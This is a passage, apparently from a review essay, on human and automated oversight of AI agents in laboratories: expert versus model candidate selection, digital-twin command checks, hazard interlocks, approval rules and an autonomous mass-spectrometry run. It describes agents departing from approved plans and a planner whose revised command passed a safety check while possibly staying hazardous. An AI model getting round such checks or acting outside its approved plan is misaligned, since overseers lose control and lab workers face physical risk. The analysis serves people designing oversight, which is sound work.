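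SynthNN did much worse when Prein and colleagues tested it on a harder set, drawn from a computed database where the unmade materials are at least physically reasonable. Only 43% of the materials it accepted had been synthesized, compared with 53% for a simple rule that accepts anything close to the hull and 76% for their own combined score. No published study has given experts this harder test. *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) claims that a newer model, SyntheFormer, has an advantage over expert judgement because learning from the full range of past syntheses corrects for human biases.

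Experts can catch problems that scores miss. In Prein and colleagues' project, the expert struck out compounds such as BaTe₂O, whose elements would not keep the required charges in a furnace full of oxygen. An and colleagues describe a similar case, NiCl₃, which the standard calculation rates as stable but a more accurate one puts far above the hull. A chemist might have guessed this, because nickel in that state tends to strip electrons from chloride and release chlorine gas. A person can also consider what the material is for and whether it is dangerous to handle, if the score doesn't include those concerns.

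The expert also had to remove materials that somebody had probably made before, and this went badly. The laboratory made either the target or another crystal form of it in nine cases. Three of the nine were nearly identical to known materials, and three more had similar structures on record. The language model and the expert had let all six through.

Experts can also keep working on a poor candidate because its intended use is promising. Slides from PARADIM (2025), an American materials-research facility, list predicted battery materials that specialists spent years trying to make. One of them, a sodium-battery cathode, lies on the hull and would store an exceptional amount of energy, but three methods of making it failed.

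### The pull of familiar chemistry

Critics of human choice also worry that chemists prefer what they know, and the historical record partly supports them. In *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) sorted 167,500 experimental crystal entries into families of similar structures and replayed them in order of publication. About 83% of newly reported formulas joined a family that already existed. In a separate comparison, 61% of experimental entries after 2010 were structurally similar to materials known up to then, compared with 36% of a public sample of GNoME's crystals. The share in older computed databases was similar to GNoME's or lower, so the difference is between computation and experiment and has little to do with AI.

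Nguyen and colleagues do not treat this as prejudice. A structure with no known relatives is hard to make because nobody has worked out the intermediate steps. At the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, targets labelled as made were on average closer to familiar structures than targets labelled inconclusive. A reviewer who rejects unfamiliar candidates will therefore probably raise the success rate and lower the chance of finding anything new.

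Replacing her with software does not remove this preference if the software learned from the same record. Most of Prein and colleagues' successes had the same structure as a known compound, possibly because the team took only the highest-scoring candidates. Whether that is a fault depends on the campaign. A company that needs a working material by spring may want familiar chemistry, but a group looking for a new class of superconductor probably doesn't.

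### A test of judgement from another field

Deciding what deserves an experiment takes more than predicting whether a crystal will form. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this broader judgement on proposals for AI-safety research rather than chemistry. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by a language model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points out of five. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

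Baig and colleagues report that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which rank among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, also scored near chance. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had little chance to think either. The labels also reflect only the researchers' preferences, since nobody ran the proposals to see which were better.

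None of these percentages carries over to crystals, but the effect of discussion is more likely to apply because it concerns how people review. Agreement between researchers was 53% before they talked, and 68% afterwards among the judgements they felt strongly about. Together with the pooled answers in the SynthNN quiz, this suggests that a laboratory would do better with two chemists who read a shortlist separately and then compare notes than with one.

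### Approving candidates, rules or samples

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each candidate, the 500 in Prein and colleagues' project would take her 83 hours, longer than the three days that the experiments took. Reviewing only the final 24 would take four hours, which is feasible, and it is the last chance to stop a particular sample before it uses up material. But each rejection removes only one candidate and doesn't change the score, so the next batch may contain the same mistake.

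Approving the scoring rule affects every candidate at once. When the composition-only score failed nine times out of nine, Prein and colleagues examined its choices, worked out why they had failed, and changed the rule. The new rule succeeded in seven of 16 measured samples. If the two rules were equally good, a difference this large would occur about one time in forty, although other parts of the procedure may have changed too. A rule's faults are hard to see before it is used, but a team can first test it in *MADE*, a 2026 benchmark that simulates whole discovery campaigns with a limited number of evaluations. *MADE* defines a discovery as a compound calculated to be stable, so a rule that exploits errors in the calculation would still score well.

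A random sample that includes rejected candidates can reveal faults that neither approval would. If a fraction *f* of the rejected candidates were actually good, a sample of *n* contains at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 10% of a rule's rejections are wrong, a reviewer who checks a random sample of eight has a 57% chance of finding at least one mistake. If 1% are wrong, the chance is only 8%, and raising it to 95% takes a sample of about 300. In a pool of 4.4 million, 1% is 44,000 materials, so a small sample can reveal a badly broken rule but will not find a rare, valuable material. In Prein and colleagues' project, the best place to sample would be the cut from 1.3 million to 15,000, which depended mostly on the score. The ban on toxic compounds was a deliberate choice, so sampling those rejections would only confirm that the software had applied it.

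These probabilities assume that the reviewer recognises good candidates, and the SynthNN quiz gives some reason to doubt that. Making a few of the rejected candidates would test this more reliably. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar test, an automated campaign that draws targets from every level of their familiarity score to see whether success falls as structures become less familiar. They note that the data needed to turn such scores into success rates do not exist yet. Giving rejected candidates two of the twelve places in each batch would use a sixth of the laboratory's capacity. Ten batches would produce 20 results, probably enough to show whether choosing by the score was better than choosing at random.

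In a laboratory like this one, a chemist's time is probably best spent approving the rule before the search and reading the final two dozen candidates, and the chemist should probably insist on both checks. Reading all 500 would take far longer and would still miss any candidates already discarded because of their scores.

### Who chooses now

Current systems divide the choice between people and AI in different ways. Ross King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot scientist originally built for drug discovery that now studies brewer's yeast. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the AI picks out promising questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. King assigns people to set research priorities, interpret the wider significance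 and oversee the ethics. Human judgement therefore comes mainly at the start and end of the work, and Wik doesn't mention anyone approving individual experiments.

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) propose leaving the choice of experiments to scientists, while AI keeps reviewing hypotheses as results arrive and records which hypothesis led to which result. Generating huge numbers of candidate answers works well in mathematics because software can check each one with almost no effort, but a biomedical test is slow and expensive and often settles only part of the question.

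## Checks before the equipment moves: simulated benches and hazard review

Once a team has chosen what to make, software turns the choice into instructions for pipettes, pumps and heaters. One plate of small reactions can take hundreds of instructions, and a person reading them would probably miss that a row of pipette tips is slightly too wide for its container. A computer can catch this easily if it has an accurate model of the bench.

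*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a Google prototype that keeps such a model for a liquid-handling robot. VERID is part of the work behind *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, an October 2026 Google Research announcement about AI agents that run biological experiments.

### Testing commands on a copy of the bench

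VERID keeps a digital copy of the bench, called a digital twin. The copy lists everything on the robot's deck, down to single wells and pipette tips, with positions, contents and liquid heights. It persists between runs, so the agent can look up how many clean tips are left from yesterday.

An AI agent queries the copy and then writes a program for one stage of the work, such as a series of dilutions. VERID duplicates the copy and runs the program on the duplicate, fast-forwarding through the incubations. It rejects the program if a tip would hit a wall, draw air from an empty well, overfill a container or enter a plate with its lid still on. It also rejects the program if the tips or reagents would run out. The agent can revise the program and try again without using any material.

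When the agent asks to run the program on the real equipment, VERID repeats the check, because the bench may have changed since the first test. In supervised runs, an operator also had to approve the program, and the approval covered only the exact script that had passed the simulation. Liu and colleagues' campaign lacked this protection, so its limits could change after approval.

During the run, VERID records video from above and the side, snapshots of the digital copy, and a log that links each line of code to the robot's movements. A person can use these records to trace a mistake afterwards, but not to prevent it.

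In one test, the agent planned to lower eight tips at once into a trough of dye. The tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the simulation rejected the move. The agent switched to seven tips, which fitted.

Zhang Mengran (2026) reports in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (*设计、实验、纠错全部自己来*) that Google describes the work as a research prototype. Scientists still review the molecular sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot. Reviewing sequences and checking protocols can stop a bad experiment before it uses any material, while a supervisor can usually only interrupt one that has already started. Delley and colleagues also propose an automatic screen that would flag any protocol for making DNA or RNA and send it for a biosecurity check.

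### Errors that the simulation accepted

VERID's simulator subtracts a volume from one well and adds it to another, but it does not model how the liquid flows. This caused a problem with the seven-tip plan. Mixing the trough left a film of concentrated dye inside the seven tips, while the eighth stayed dry. The film later washed into the samples and added about 4.9 microlitres of dye to each 12-microlitre transfer, an excess of roughly 40%.

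Seven of the eight tips were delivering too much, which at first made the eighth look faulty because its readings were 28% to 47% lower than the others. The agent discovered this when it repeated the mixing with a different tip left dry and the low reading moved to that tip. The simulation had prevented a collision but then accepted a workaround that spoiled the measurements.

Another test went wrong in a similar way, and this time a person found the cause. The agent was supposed to halve the concentration of a dye at each step across a plate, but for most dyes each step reduced it by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. Ten steps at 1.45 dilute a sample about 41-fold instead of 1,024-fold, so the last well would be about 25 times too concentrated. The agent suspected poor mixing. The operator watched the side-view video and saw dense dye settling at the bottom of the wells and some tips pressed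 against the well floor. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing over the full height of the liquid brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

The copy can also drift from the real bench. If a robot draws one microlitre more per transfer than the copy assumes, after 96 transfers the reservoir holds 96 microlitres less than the copy shows. A check against the copy could then approve a transfer from a nearly empty reservoir. In a later test, VERID's agents found that drawing from nearly empty wells introduced air bubbles, and they set a minimum volume to leave behind.

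Other projects deal with drift by monitoring the robot. *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026) describes RAINBOT, a cheap pipetting robot with a simulated copy. The copy follows the commands sent to the robot, so alone it would show the robot in the right place even if a motor had slipped. A webcam records the true position for comparison. *AEGIS* (Setty, 2026) similarly combines a check of the protocol beforehand with monitoring while the robot works.

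A copy can also be wrong from the start. In *Self-Building Labs* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped build the digital laboratory, partly from photographs and equipment documents, and also generated the workflows to run in it. If the model misjudged the position of a shelf, the collision check would use the same wrong position. Someone should measure the bench independently before trusting the check. This might take an afternoon and only needs repeating when the equipment moves.

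### When the robot works and the experiment doesn't

An experiment can go as planned and still produce a false result. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), another Google project, used AI agents to design aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a chosen protein. One target was myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. The agents had three rounds of about 1,000 candidates each. Each candidate cost $1 to $3, and each round took one to two weeks.

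The agents concentrated on a family of folded strands that bound strongly, and the results seemed to be improving. Zhang Mengran recounts that controls then showed many of the strands weren't really recognising myoglobin. Specificity for the target had fallen from 75.0% to 19.1%. The agents changed their design rules and brought it back to 72.4%.

A check like VERID's would not have stopped the misleading experiment, because every well could have received the right volume of the right liquid. The problem was the interpretation of the measurement, since a strand that sticks to almost anything also sticks to myoglobin. Repeating the measurement would not have revealed this, because the strand would have stuck again.

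Software can still do part of this job. A fixed rule could reject any binding plate that lacks wells with an unrelated protein, much as VERID rejects a plate with its lid on. But somebody has to choose the right unrelated protein and decide how much binding to it is too much. A scientist with ten minutes to review a plate should probably spend them checking the controls and leave the volumes to the simulator. At $1 to $3 per candidate, a wasted round costs a few thousand dollars at most, so a missed control was affordable here. It would matter more in a study with scarce patient samples.

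Both reviews would miss some problems, such as a plate that has perfect controls but contains the wrong cells. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination and sample mix-ups among the persistent difficulties of biological experiments.

### Valid commands that are dangerous

VERID also has rules against combining incompatible chemicals, but Delley and colleagues tested it only with food colouring and water, so those rules were never triggered. Such rules will matter more as automated laboratories take on more kinds of chemistry, which is why Leong and colleagues (2024), in *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories*, want developers to put safeguards first. *Safe-SDL* uses the term "syntax-to-safety gap" for the difference between a command that software can execute and one that is safe to execute.

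Heat release is a simple example. Suppose a reaction gives off 100 kilojoules, the cooling system can remove 200 watts, and warming the mixture by 1 °C takes 2 kilojoules. If a robot adds the last reagent over 30 minutes and each portion reacts on arrival, the reaction gives off about 56 watts, which the cooling system can remove. If the robot adds it all at once and it reacts within a minute, the heat output averages nearly 1,700 watts. The cooling system removes 12 kilojoules in that minute, and the other 88 heat the mixture by 44 °C. That could boil a solvent or set off another reaction. Both commands specify the same reagent, volume and flask, so both would pass a check for collisions and overflow.

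*Safe-SDL* describes a case of this kind but doesn't name the reaction. An AI planner issued a command to add the catalyst in a single dose, and a simulation predicted that the temperature would jump to 300 °C. The software blocked the command and suggested adding the catalyst more slowly. The planner then proposed adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and this plan passed the check.

A chemist might still have questioned the second plan. A reaction does not use up its catalyst, so if all the reactants are already in the flask, the first few drops of catalyst could be enough to start the whole reaction. Adding one of the reactants slowly is often safer, because the robot can stop adding it if the temperature climbs. Whether this applied here depends on the chemistry, and a simulation would reveal the problem only if it modelled the reaction well.

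*Safe-SDL* checks each operation in six phases. The software records the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the operation and tests the prediction against the safety limits. Only then does it carry out the operation, and afterwards it confirms the result with sensors. A second safeguard acts while the experiment runs. It uses a safety margin *h*, for example the maximum temperature minus the current one, and limits how quickly the margin may shrink:

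rate at which *h* falls ≤ γ*h*.

With a maximum of 80 °C and γ = 0.1 per minute, a mixture at 60 °C may warm by at most 2 °C a minute, and one at 78 °C by at most 0.2 °C. If the AI requests faster heating, the controller changes the request only as much as needed to stay within the limit.

The guarantee holds only if the equipment can control the temperature. No controller can keep the mixture below 80 °C once the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling removes it. Slower heating can change the product, so the chemist needs to know when the controller has intervened.

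Both safeguards depend on knowing how the reaction behaves. For new reactions, *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions about heat until someone measures it. In a laboratory that looks for new chemistry, many of the refusals will therefore affect the experiments it cares about most, and a person will have to decide which refusals to override.

Some hazards appear long after the command, while the robot is waiting. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose monitoring that continues through these waits. Their method puts every limit on a common scale and watches the smallest margin:

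margin = min( (*T*max − *T*) / *s*₁, (*F*max − *F*) / *s*₂, (*d* − *d*min) / *s*₃ ),

where *T* is temperature, *F* is contact force, *d* is the robot's distance from protected glassware, and the scales *s* are fixed beforehand. Suppose the three terms are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. The margin is then 0.2, and a laboratory that requires 0.25 would stop the robot for being too close to the glass, however cool the flask.

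The proposed system would also stop if a sensor reading was missing or out of date, and it would log the request and the safety decision before sending any new command. The log would let an investigator distinguish a bad proposal from a bad approval or a device failure. Zhang and colleagues have built the basic control and logging software but have not yet done the safety tests.

### Interlocks, AI reviewers and human sign-off

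A laboratory can have fixed interlocks, an AI system that reviews commands for hazards, a person who signs off, or some combination.

| Check | Time to decide | Dangers it tends to miss | Safe work it tends to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interlock | Milliseconds for a device limit | Anything nobody wrote a rule for | Work just outside cautious limits |
| AI hazard reviewer | Seconds to minutes | Hazards absent from the description, or misread | Unusual work that resembles a known hazard |
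| Human sign-off | Minutes of reading, often hours of waiting | Small details in long lists, especially when tired | Unfamiliar work, or work that is hard to explain |

Some equipment acts too quickly for a person to interrupt it. *Safe-SDL* mentions a heating method that passes 3,000 kelvin (about 2,700 °C) within milliseconds, so only an automatic device could stop it.

The error rates are much less certain. *Safe-SDL* argues that AI models cannot supervise themselves because they often overlook hazards in *LabSafety Bench* (2024). That benchmark uses 404 written laboratory scenarios to test whether a model can list the hazards and predict the consequences of an unsafe action. Models have improved so much since 2024 that a laboratory should test the one it plans to use. Hazards are also easier to spot in a written scenario than on a real bench, because the description already picks out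 the relevant objects. *LABSHIELD* (2026) adds images and points out that laboratory hazards such as transparent glassware can be hard to see.

Even a fairly accurate AI reviewer can stop more safe commands than a person can carefully check. Suppose 5 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, and the AI stops 95% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. It will stop about 55 commands, 50 of them safe. At ten minutes each, a chemist would need more than nine hours to review them, and she would probably be reading less carefully by the fortieth false alarm. If the AI stopped only 1% of the safe commands, she would have about 15 to review, which would take two and a half hours.

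A second check helps most when it misses different dangers from the first. If an AI reviewer misses 5% of dangers and a chemist misses 20%, together they miss 1%, provided their mistakes are unrelated. But if the inventory lists the wrong chemical for a bottle, both will approve the same bad mixture. *Safe-SDL* describes an incident in which a mass spectrometer could not distinguish the intended product from a by-product of the same mass. The system continued to the next steps, where any hazard check would have assumed the wrong contents. To remedy this, the laboratory added a second kind of measurement.

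*Safe-SDL* recommends giving a system more freedom only after an incident-free record, typically of hundreds of operations, but a record of that length doesn't rule out frequent incidents. If *n* independent operations produce no incidents, the 95% upper confidence bound on the incident rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 operations that bound is 1%, so a robot that performs 100 operations a day could still average one incident a day.

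Planting faults gives quicker answers. Zhang and colleagues want laboratories to do this in a controlled setting and report the share of hazards stopped, the share of normal actions refused, and the time from a failure to a safe state. If a check stopped all of 60 planted faults, its miss rate for faults of that kind would probably be below 5%. Delley and colleagues describe individual mistakes that VERID caught but give no such rates. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026), which introduces a shared specification for AI agents that operate laboratory equipment, lists safety evaluations among the things Anthropic still wants to build with the standard's first users.

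### Approval for anything not in the protocol

Le Cong, a Stanford professor and co-founder of LabOS, recommends in the biotechnology magazine GEN that an AI agent's instructions include a default for unforeseen situations: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." He would also have people judge the risk of actions such as editing a human gene.

Cong doesn't estimate how often the rule would stop the work. If a run has *N* actions and a fraction *q* of them are not in the protocol, the expected number of stops is *qN*, and the chance of finishing without one is (1 − *q*)ᴺ. With 500 actions and *q* = 1%, the run would stop five times on average and have less than a 1% chance of never stopping. The average wait for a reviewer who works eight hours a day is 5.3 hours, so five stops of that length would add more than a day to the run.

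VERID's agents departed from their plans even when handling only food colouring. After one instrument error, the agent removed the plate from the reader, recalibrated the empty reader, and put the plate back. In the trough test, it resumed after a communication failure, then designed an extra experiment to find out why the readings were wrong. Cong's rule would probably have required at least three approvals across these two tasks.

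Some agents also got better results by changing the plan. Delley and colleagues gave agents unknown mixtures of dyes to identify, and compared agents that had to commit to the whole experiment at the start with agents that could revise it as results came in. The agent that could revise had a lower error score in the first challenge (85 against 205) and the last (58 against 162). In the middle challenge, revising made the error worse (307 against 142), partly because the agent added concentrated dyes that overloaded the camera. These are single runs, so they are weak evidence of the average benefit, but a laboratory that blocks every unplanned change would lose the helpful revisions as well as the harmful ones.

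The number of stops also depends on how specific the protocol is. "Dilute the samples" permits almost any pipetting, so it would cause fewer stops than a list of individual movements. If the agent writes the protocol itself, it can include whatever it intends to do, and the rule protects nobody unless a person approves the protocol first. For example, adding the catalyst in a single dose would pass if the protocol called for it.

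Cong also words the rule only as an instruction to the agent, which has to recognise that it is leaving the protocol and then choose to ask. It would be safer to have separate software compare each command with the approved list and hold back anything that isn't on it.

Zhang and colleagues' framework suggests a way to reduce the number of pauses for approval. It labels irreversible operations so that the software can require a higher level of approval for them. An unlisted but harmless action, such as reading a plate a second time, could go ahead and be logged, while adding an unlisted reagent would wait for a person. The labels would need care, since even a second reading can matter if the samples evaporate or react in the meantime. Stopping a pump or switching off a heater should not normally have to wait, because an agent that asks for permission at 2 a.m. might not get an answer until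 9 a.m.

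## A plan approved twice, then a pause after every measurement

An agent can usually read a plate of coloured liquid twice without harm, but nobody can repeat a reading in secondary ion mass spectrometry, because it destroys the spot being measured. A beam of ions knocks atoms and small clusters off the surface of a solid, and the instrument weighs the ones that come off with an electric charge. As the beam digs a crater, the readings show how the composition changes with depth.

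*PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran an instrument of this kind at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A researcher reviewed the plan twice before the run started. During the run, the agent paused after every measurement to judge the data and decide what to do next. The paper calls these pauses "checkpoints", but they are not human reviews.

### Why the review cannot wait

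The beam settings have to suit the speed at which the sample wears away. In the films that Ievlev and colleagues studied, this speed varied by about 50%, and nobody can be sure of it until the beam is on. Instrument makers sell software that runs a list of measurements overnight without checking the data. A researcher may find the next morning that a setting was wrong and see at once how to correct it, but by then there is a useless crater at every spot on the list.

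A bad plan does less harm when the measurement leaves the sample intact. In *Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI* (2026), an agent measured how a magnetic compound responded at 85 points across a range of magnetic fields, looked at the results, and changed the plan to 25 points with six readings each. A badly designed first survey would have wasted little more than some instrument time.

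With a destructive method, the remedy is to keep part of the sample in reserve. Before the run, the Oak Ridge system had a list of 144 unused positions, which the team had located from images of the sample holder. The plan set some positions aside for tuning the beam and others as spares for repeating failed measurements. Zhang and colleagues propose a scheduler that can retry, compensate or abort when a step fails. Here a retry means moving to a fresh spot, because the crater left by a measurement can't be undone.

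The number of spares depends on how often measurements fail. Five of the 35 at Oak Ridge did, or one in seven. If each measurement fails independently with probability *q*, a study that needs 24 good ones uses on average

spares = 24 × *q* / (1 − *q*),

which is four when *q* is one in seven. Eight spares would be enough about 97% of the time. Real failures often come in groups, because a fault in the beam can spoil several measurements in a row, and a spare spot on one film is no use for another. The Oak Ridge team had far more positions than it needed. On a sample with room for only 30 craters, each wrong decision would have mattered more.

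### Two reviews and a set of limits

The researcher first describes the scientific question, the samples, the data quality required and what to do when a measurement fails, all in ordinary language. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, turns this into a plan. At the first review, the researcher asks whether these are the right measurements to answer the question. The agent then writes the plan as a program containing the safety limits, the settings and the sequence of steps. At the second review, the researcher asks whether the program is safe to run, and reads the limits first. She then has to start the run by hand. Planning took 20 to 30 minutes in all.

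The agent writes its own limits, but a person approves them and separate software enforces them. The agent writes each decision to a shared file instead of controlling the instrument directly. A control program reads the file and determines when it can safely apply the change. The agent can request only the operations that the software offers.

The plan review took twelve exchanges and found several mistakes. A limit on the height of the sample stage would have excluded every registered position. One correction kept all the repeats on one film together so that the settings could not change between them. The researcher also confirmed which film was in which position, because the data would not have revealed a mix-up.

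The height limit was too tight, which is the easier kind of mistake to find because the stage would not have moved. A limit that is too loose causes no trouble until the stage makes a move the limit should have blocked. Someone reviewing limits that an agent wrote should probably spend most of her time looking for loose ones.

### Four decisions after each measurement

At each pause, the plan let the agent accept the measurement and go on, correct a setting and repeat the measurement on a spare spot, repeat it once with the same settings, or stop and ask a person. For most findings, the plan specified in advance which of these the agent should do.

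| Finding | Response in the approved plan |
|---|---|
| Too few or too many data points across the film | Correct the sputtering time and repeat on a spare spot |
| Distorted depth profile | Repeat once unchanged, then flag it and go on |
| Whole signal weaker or stronger, ratios intact | Flag it and go on |
| Detector overloaded, or an expected signal missing | Stop and ask |
| Second failure of the same measurement, or anything else | Stop and ask |

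The correction followed a formula. The instrument alternates between measuring and sputtering (digging with the beam), so a longer sputtering time means fewer data points on the way down. The researcher wanted 50 to 60 points across each film, and the agent aimed for the middle:

new sputtering time = current time × points measured / 55.

A person could do this sum in seconds. The agent's advantage is that it is there to do it after each of 35 measurements.

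### The blind run

The test used four tungsten oxide films, each about 45 nanometres thick and containing a buried layer enriched in oxygen-18, a heavy form of oxygen. The films differed in composition. The team shuffled them before mounting and did not tell the agent which film was which. It also removed earlier results on these films from everything the agent could read. The agent had to find the depth, thickness and oxygen-18 content of each buried layer and rank the films by enrichment.

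The session took 8.1 hours and produced 35 measurements: 24 planned ones, six for tuning and reference, and five repeats, each made on a spare spot after the agent rejected the original. Of the 30 measurements the agent accepted, 21 met every criterion. The other nine presumably include tuning runs and measurements with small deviations that the agent judged harmless.

Three of the five failures came from an assumption in the plan that both reviews had let through. The agent tuned the sputtering time on the first film to a setting of 11, and the plan then used 11 for all four films. Ievlev and colleagues note that a human operator would typically have assumed the same. The second film gave 48 data points, so the formula returned 9.6 and the agent chose 10. The third gave 66 points and needed 13, and the fourth gave 45 and needed 9. The highest setting was 44% above the lowest. These corrections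 used three spots, but tuning each film separately beforehand would have used at least as many.

After the analysis, the team opened the sealed reference data. The agent had ranked the four films correctly. The gases used to make them contained 50%, 25%, 16.7% and 12.5% oxygen-18, and in one of the instrument's two modes the measured values were 45.7%, 23.1%, 16.0% and 11.4%. The relative sputtering speeds the agent had worked out during the run agreed to about 1% with crater depths the team had measured earlier with a fine mechanical probe.

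The sputtering speeds are better evidence than the ranking of the four films, which would be right by chance one time in 24. The speeds show that the corrections followed a real property of the films. They are much weaker evidence that the agent would reliably reject a bad measurement, because the run contained only one unexpected fault and the team planted none.

### The fault in the ion source

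About an hour into the run, at 10:04, the ion source that supplies the measuring beam lost emission during a measurement on the first film. The agent rejected the measurement and repeated it on a spare spot, as the plan prescribed for a temporary fault. The repeat finished, but its signal was about 30% too weak. The agent concluded that the problem was persistent and came from the beam, not the film, so it stopped and asked for help instead of using up a third spot. An operator realigned the source, the next attempt passed, and the agent continued.

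Operation resumed 13 minutes after the measurement that had triggered the call. A routine measurement took about 11 minutes at that stage, and Ievlev and colleagues put the extra delay at about two minutes. The operator was still watching the first few measurements that morning, or had only just stopped, so this is close to the shortest delay to expect. If the call had come overnight, stopping would still have protected the spare spots, which is its main benefit, but the instrument would have sat idle until morning.

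It is less clear whether the weak measurement was unusable. The approved plan allowed a uniformly weaker signal if the ratios were intact, and the oxygen-18 share measured on the first film held steady while the signal varied by 32% over the study. Under a strict reading of that rule, the repeat might have passed. Stopping was still sensible because nobody knew whether the source would get worse.

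### How much of the day needed a person

The operator attended for 40 minutes of the 8.1 hours, to launch the run, watch the first measurements and realign the source. Nobody had to intervene at the instrument during the last 6.7 hours, which covered 28 measurements.

The event log shows that a person was still involved, with human messages to the agent at 10:52 and 15:45, both within those 6.7 hours. The later one told the agent to run to completion with full autonomy, so the researcher may have watched the earlier part of the day more closely than the 40 minutes suggest. Ievlev and colleagues estimate that the whole study, including planning and analysis, took roughly two hours of a researcher's attention. The measurements alone would have taken a full working day by hand.

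If a person had instead approved each of the 35 measurements, at five minutes each, the session would have taken about 2.9 hours (36%) longer and ended shortly after 8 p.m. instead of at 5:13 p.m. If the reviewer left at five, the last three hours of work would have moved to the next morning, and the beam could have drifted overnight between measurements of the films being compared. Asking a person about only the five rejected measurements would have added 25 minutes (5%), but she would not have seen any bad measurements that the agent accepted.

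An unattended queue would have been faster than either, but much worse. With one setting throughout, three of the four films would have fallen outside the required range. Each film had three planned measurements in each of the instrument's two modes, so 18 of the 24 measurements would have been out of range. The second film would have missed the range by only two points, and some of its data might still have been useful. But the study was meant to compare the films at similar depth resolution. The queue's measurements would not have allowed that, and no one would have known until the end.

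### When a pause would spoil the experiment

Pausing after each measurement worked because a cold, solid film in a vacuum chamber barely changes during a pause. Ievlev and colleagues give a diffusion experiment as an example where the sample does change, because atoms are spreading through a heated material and the time between measurements is part of the result. They would run such a series without interruption and have the agent judge it as a whole.

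A real experiment of this type shows how little time there is for a pause. In *Direct Visualization of Chemical Transport in Solid-State Chemical Reactions*, Pham, Tieu and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of mass spectrometry to watch sodium move from a glass coating into the oxide layer on steel. They heated the sample from 50 °C to 850 °C at one degree per second, which took about 13 minutes, and recorded an image every 1.4 seconds. To calculate how fast the sodium diffused, they used its advance between 260 °C and 400 °C, which took 140 seconds.

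Suppose a reviewer had held the sample at 400 °C for five minutes to check the images. Atoms diffuse over a distance of roughly

distance ≈ √(*D* × time),

where *D*, the diffusion coefficient, grows with temperature. With the values that Pham and colleagues report, the sodium would have moved nearly two micrometres during the pause, about three times as far as during the entire climb from 260 °C. Their formula for extracting *D* assumes steady heating, so it would have given the wrong answer. Cooling the sample for the review would not have solved this, because cooling and reheating also move the sodium.

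Ordinary biology has the same problem. In an example from *StaggR*, a program for scheduling laboratory work, a scientist preserves each sample of cells in formaldehyde for 15 minutes. Too much or too little time can distort what the microscope later shows. A five-minute wait for a reviewer's answer would lengthen the treatment by a third.

Where to pause is therefore a scientific decision, and the plan that a person approves should include it. If a series has to run without a break, a laboratory can review the plan more carefully beforehand, try the settings on a sacrificial sample, and leave only automatic checks running during the series. A fault may then ruin the whole series instead of one spot, so the laboratory should keep whole samples as spares.

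### Whether fixed rules would have done as well

Ievlev and colleagues concede that most decisions in their run followed rules. A conventional program could have accepted the measurements that met every criterion and made the three corrections. They later wrote such a program, and it reproduced the run's sequence of decisions from the logged data. They also write that nobody had scripted the three corrections, but this is true only in a narrow sense, because the approved plan contained the formula.

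They say the agent was needed for tasks that no criterion anticipated. It traced the weak signal to the beam rather than the sample, and during the run it established the reference values it used to judge later measurements. They argue that a program is easy to write once the events of a run are known, but that covering every possible fault beforehand takes far more work than the study justifies.

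This is a reasonable argument about effort, but the ion-source fault supports it less than they suggest. They contrast the agent with a fixed script that would have gone on taking poor measurements. But a program containing the approved rules could have stopped after the second failure, as the plan required. The operator would then have found the instrument halted with no diagnosis, and might have needed a few more minutes to find the cause. A simple alarm on the beam current would probably have caught this fault too, if someone had thought to include one.

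Sergei Kalinin, one of the researchers behind *PACE-SIMS*, also worked on a design that gives fixed programs more of the work. *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) assigns to ordinary algorithms any task whose correct output can be specified and checked without knowing the scientific context. The agent handles the rest, such as judging whether another measurement would help to answer the question. The researchers tested the agent's consistency by having it assess seven measured curves ten times each. Its verdicts changed little on curves that were clearly good or clearly bad, but it was less certain about the intermediate ones. A laboratory could have the agent judge a doubtful measurement several times, then call a person if the answers differ.

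Agents also seem to be better at running instruments than at interpreting the results. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 37 physics tasks on simulated instruments that replayed real data. The agents met 70% to 83% of the criteria for taking measurements but only 28% to 46% of those for analysing them. The models were older than the one at Oak Ridge, and their tasks required much harder reasoning than counting data points. When the agents were given clean data and did not have to take the measurements, their analysis improved a good deal, with one model, Opus 4.6, rising from 46% to 79%. This supports the arrangement at Oak Ridge, where separate software reduced gigabytes of raw data to a few curves before the agent judged them.

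### What the reviews could still change

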